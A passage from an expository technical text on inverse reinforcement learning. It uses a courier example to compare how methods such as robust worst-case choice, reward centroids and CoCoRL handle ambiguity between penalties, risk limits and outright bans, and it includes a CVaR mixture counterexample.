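Suppose the learner has seen only the refusal at g = 5 and p = 0.02, and the new city offers a gain of 10 at the same risk.

| What the courier really has | If the learner takes the long route | If the learner takes the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 400 | forgoes 2 per trip | correct |
| Risk aversion, worst 5%, loss 20 | forgoes 2 per trip | correct |
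| Limit of 0.01 per trip | correct | runs twice the allowed risk |
| Ban | correct | has a 2% chance of a violation |

Over 100 trips, a learner that mistakes a penalty on risk for a ban forgoes 200 units. The opposite mistake, treating a ban as a penalty, gives it an 87% chance of entering the zone at least once during those trips.

Expected value can't settle the choice, because a ban has no exchange rate between violations and reward. To see this, suppose the learner gives a ban a probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 400 a probability of 0.9, and counts a violation of the ban as a loss of M. The short route is then worth

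0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 0.02M) = 2.8 − 0.002M

The learner should take the short route if M is below 1,400 and the long route if M is above it. If the probability of a ban is only 0.01, the threshold rises to 10,400. Neither the courier's behavior nor the idea of a ban determines M. Making M infinite doesn't solve the problem, because even a one-in-a-million probability of a ban would then outweigh any gain.

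The learner still has a reason to start with the long route if it may find out more later. Once somebody confirms that the courier would have entered the zone for a large enough gain, the learner can switch routes and lose nothing further, but it can't undo an entry into the zone. This argument weakens if the learner will never find out, since it then keeps losing 2 units per trip indefinitely.

### Reporting the whole feasible set

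Before choosing, the learner can report every explanation that fits and show where their predictions differ. After the one refusal, all the explanations in the first comparison of the four couriers predict that the courier would also refuse a gain of 8 at a risk of 0.04 and would accept a profitable short cut with no risk. Their predictions differ for a gain of 10 at a risk of 0.02, so a person can concentrate on trips like that one.

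Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn such a report into a decision. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how much that could cost. They choose instead the option x whose worst loss over the whole set R is smallest:

min over x of max over r in R of loss(r, x)

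For the courier, the set contains every penalty K of 250 or more. The long route does worst when K is 250, where it forgoes 5 per trip. The short route loses 0.02K − 10 per trip, which has no upper limit, so the robust choice is the long route.

A cap on the penalty changes the result. If K can't exceed 1,000, the short route loses at most 10 per trip, and the robust choice is to take it on a third of trips, which limits the loss to 3.33 per trip at either end of the range. A cap is therefore a substantive assumption, because it limits how bad any violation can be, and this one leads the learner to take a risk that a ban would forbid.

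Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. Without a cap, it is 5 per trip. If the courier had also refused a gain of 8 at a risk of 0.02, the penalty would be at least 400 and the uninformativeness would fall to 2. When it is too high, they recommend collecting more feedback, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available.

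They also find that when the learner has to output a single reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set and so fail to explain the demonstrations it came from.

### Taking the strictest explanation

A learner can also act on the strictest explanation that fits, which for the courier is the ban. Some rules for choosing a reward favor strict explanations even though they contain no explicit bans. In their work on learning without an optimal demonstrator, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy known to be worse. If the baseline in the courier example always takes the short route at g = 5 and p = 0.02, the gap is 0.02K − 5, so the rule would pick the largest penalty K that the learner's other assumptions allow.

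Strictness can do more harm than forgoing a gain, because a learned ban may also be too wide. Qadri and colleagues showed that methods that infer bans recover all the states from which failure is inevitable, and those states depend on the vehicle. Their proof starts from the fact that a demonstrator who avoids failure must also avoid every state that inevitably leads to it. Banning only the failure and banning all of those states therefore produce identical demonstrations, and the data can't separate the two rules.

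They also work out what happens when the learner applies a ban learned from one vehicle to another. A ban learned from a clumsy vehicle makes an agile one needlessly cautious. A ban learned from an extremely agile vehicle covers little more than the obstacle, because that vehicle can turn away at the last moment. A clumsy vehicle can use this ban and work out for itself how early it has to turn. A ban learned from a moderately agile vehicle is too strict for a clumsy one, because the banned region is already larger than the obstacle and the clumsy vehicle has to turn early enough to avoid all of it. In the worst case, the ban leaves the new vehicle with no allowed path.

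As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one ban for each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that appear in every ban. This would approximate the true obstacle if each ban were learned perfectly. It is risky otherwise, because if one vehicle's data missed part of the obstacle, the combined ban would omit that part too.

### Averaging over explanations

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider planning for the worst case too conservative and picking a feasible reward arbitrarily too optimistic, so they minimize the average loss over the feasible rewards. This is equivalent to planning with the average reward. The loss under each reward is the best achievable total minus the learner's total. The learner's choice doesn't affect the best achievable total, and the learner's total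 is linear in the reward, so its average over the feasible rewards equals its total under the average reward.

For the courier, only the average penalty matters. If K is equally likely to be 400 or 1,000, the average is 700, the short route is worth −4, and the learner stays on the long one. If K is 400 with probability 0.99 and 20,000 with probability 0.01, the average is 596 and the learner still takes the long route. Giving a ban any positive probability would make the average infinite, which is a version of the earlier problem with M.

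When the learner knows nothing about the reward beyond the demonstrations, and the demonstrator always acts optimally, the average gives a reward of 1 to each action the demonstrator took and 0 to each alternative it passed up in the same state. In states the demonstrator never visited, all actions get the same reward. Planning with these rewards mostly replays the demonstrator's actions. In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every arrow action, and an agent following the resulting policy still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same places.

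A courier program built this way would take the long route even after the city abolished the zone. If its state description included the gain and the risk, a trip with g = 10 would count as a new state, and the program would not rank one route above another.

If the demonstrator chooses somewhat randomly, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. That logarithm is minus infinity for an action it never takes, so the algorithm raises very low frequencies to a minimum chosen by the programmer. In choosing this minimum, the programmer in effect sets a finite penalty for breaking a ban. A minimum of 0.001, for example, gives an action the demonstrator never takes a reward of −6.9.

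The average also depends on which rewards the learner treats as equally likely. A common choice is to let each reward vary uniformly between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice favors some policies over others before the learner sees any data. They construct sets of rewards that remove this bias in the demonstration environment, though not necessarily in the new one.

### Staying within demonstrated behavior

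*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* presents CoCoRL, a method that classifies policies as safe without inferring what the demonstrators wanted. It needs several demonstrators who obeyed the same limits, though their rewards may differ. It describes each demonstrator's behavior by the average values of features such as speed, distance to the next car or time in a forbidden cell. It then treats a policy as safe if its averages match a mixture of the demonstrators' averages.

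As before, this holds for limits on average cost if each cost is a weighted sum of the features. Each demonstrator is a point in feature space, and the safe set is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Each flat side of the shape is a linear limit on the features, so the learner can use a standard algorithm for constrained problems to maximize a new reward within these limits.

Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the shape, some combination of rewards and limits makes every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied enough rewards, the shape eventually includes the best safe policy for new rewards of the same kind. This may take many demonstrators, because the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. If the learner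 has to estimate the averages from samples, it can guarantee only that, with high probability, a policy in the shape exceeds the limits by at most a small amount.

In gridworlds with 20 goals and 10 cells with a limit on how often the agent could visit them, the method stayed safe when the team changed the goals and when it removed the randomness from the agent's moves. Three methods that learned a reward or penalty instead were unsafe in every setting, including the original one.

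The team also simulated a road intersection, where the learner saw cars turn left and right and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the optimizer found no policy inside the safe set, so the car stood still before the intersection, which the team counted as safe. With learned penalties, the cars usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed too closely. These violations became much more common when the team combined a learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

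### Which limits survive a mixture

Suppose one courier always takes the long route and another always takes a short cut with a risk of 0.004. CoCoRL then allows an average of up to 0.004 entries per trip. At g = 10 and p = 0.02, the learner may take the short route on a fifth of its trips, which brings in an average of 2 units per trip over all trips. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the couriers are cautious.

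If the couriers obey a limit on their average number of entries, the plan is safe. If they obey a ban, every courier has zero entries, so the learner must also average zero. This works as long as entries are among the features.

The method works for a limit on the overall probability of a violation if one feature records whether a trip included a violation, because the average of that feature is the probability. A feature that counts entries into forbidden blocks is not enough. In the earlier example, a wrong turn with probability 0.004 led through three forbidden blocks, an average of 0.012 entries. A policy that enters a single block with probability 0.012 has the same average but breaks a 0.01 limit on the probability of a violation, which the first policy meets. The method can also fail for a limit on each chosen route, because mixing doesn't make any single short trip safer.

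At g = 10, a courier with a penalty of 400 would take the short route every time, for a net value of 2 per trip. The plan achieves only a fifth of that value. The same holds for the risk-averse courier.

**Limits on CVaR.** Suppose a company requires CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, to be at most 1. One policy always loses exactly 1. Another loses 2 with probability 0.025 and otherwise nothing, so half of its worst 5% of outcomes are losses of 2 and the other half are 0. Both have a CVaR of 1 and meet the limit.

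Now toss a fair coin to decide which policy to follow. The result is a loss of 2 with probability 0.0125 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.5. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of all the losses of 2 and enough losses of 1 to fill the rest:

(0.0125 × 2 + 0.0375 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.25

The mixture exceeds a CVaR limit that both of its policies meet. Half of the second policy's worst 5% of outcomes are harmless, but in the mixture, losses of 1 from the first policy replace them. A mixture's CVaR can be higher than the weighted average of its policies' CVaRs, but never lower.

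The failure can be far worse if the only feature is the average loss. A policy that loses 20 with probability 0.05 has a CVaR of 20, but CoCoRL would accept it because its average loss is the same as that of the policy that always loses 1.

A learner that knows the losses can avoid both failures by calculating the CVaR of its plan directly. If it doesn't know which fraction β the company uses, it can require the plan to have no higher CVaR than a single demonstrated policy at every β. This requirement is sometimes stricter than CoCoRL, but it is safe for any limit on CVaR, provided the losses mean the same in the new city.

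### When the risks are wrong as well

So far the learner has known the transition probabilities in both cities. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that none of the three standard models of how a demonstrator chooses is robust to a wrong model of the dynamics or a wrong discount factor. Suppose the courier refused a gain of 5 at a true risk of 0.01, but the learner's old map gave the risk as 0.02. The refusal implies a penalty of at least 500, but the learner infers only that it is at least 250 and settles on 300. In the new city, with an accurate map, the learner accepts a gain of 8 at a risk of 0.02, which the courier would have refused.

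Recent work on robustness mostly addresses this kind of error, not the tie between explanations. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations from a single environment to train a policy that does well under the worst transition probabilities within some distance of those in the demonstrations. In simulated control tasks with altered dynamics, it was more robust than earlier methods. A courier program could likewise plan for a risk of 0.03 if its map gave a range from 0.01 to 0.03. If the short route gained it 10, it would then refuse that route at a penalty of 400 and accept it at a penalty of 250, so it would still need to know the penalty.

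Zhang and colleagues analyze how errors in the learned dynamics affect the position of the inferred boundary. Their formulation requires the demonstrator to satisfy the constraint with probability 1, so better dynamics can improve the estimate of where the prohibited region begins, but can't show that the demonstrator would have entered it for a large enough reward.

The way researchers compare methods can favor one explanation. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* ranks methods by how well they trade reward against constraint violations, then repeats the ranking with a deduction for unstable results. Its own method came first on one navigation task and second on two other tasks in the stricter ranking. Such a score puts reward and violations on one scale, which makes sense if the demonstrator would accept a violation for enough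 reward. If the demonstrator treats a zone as prohibited, a method that earns more reward by entering it slightly more often has done worse.
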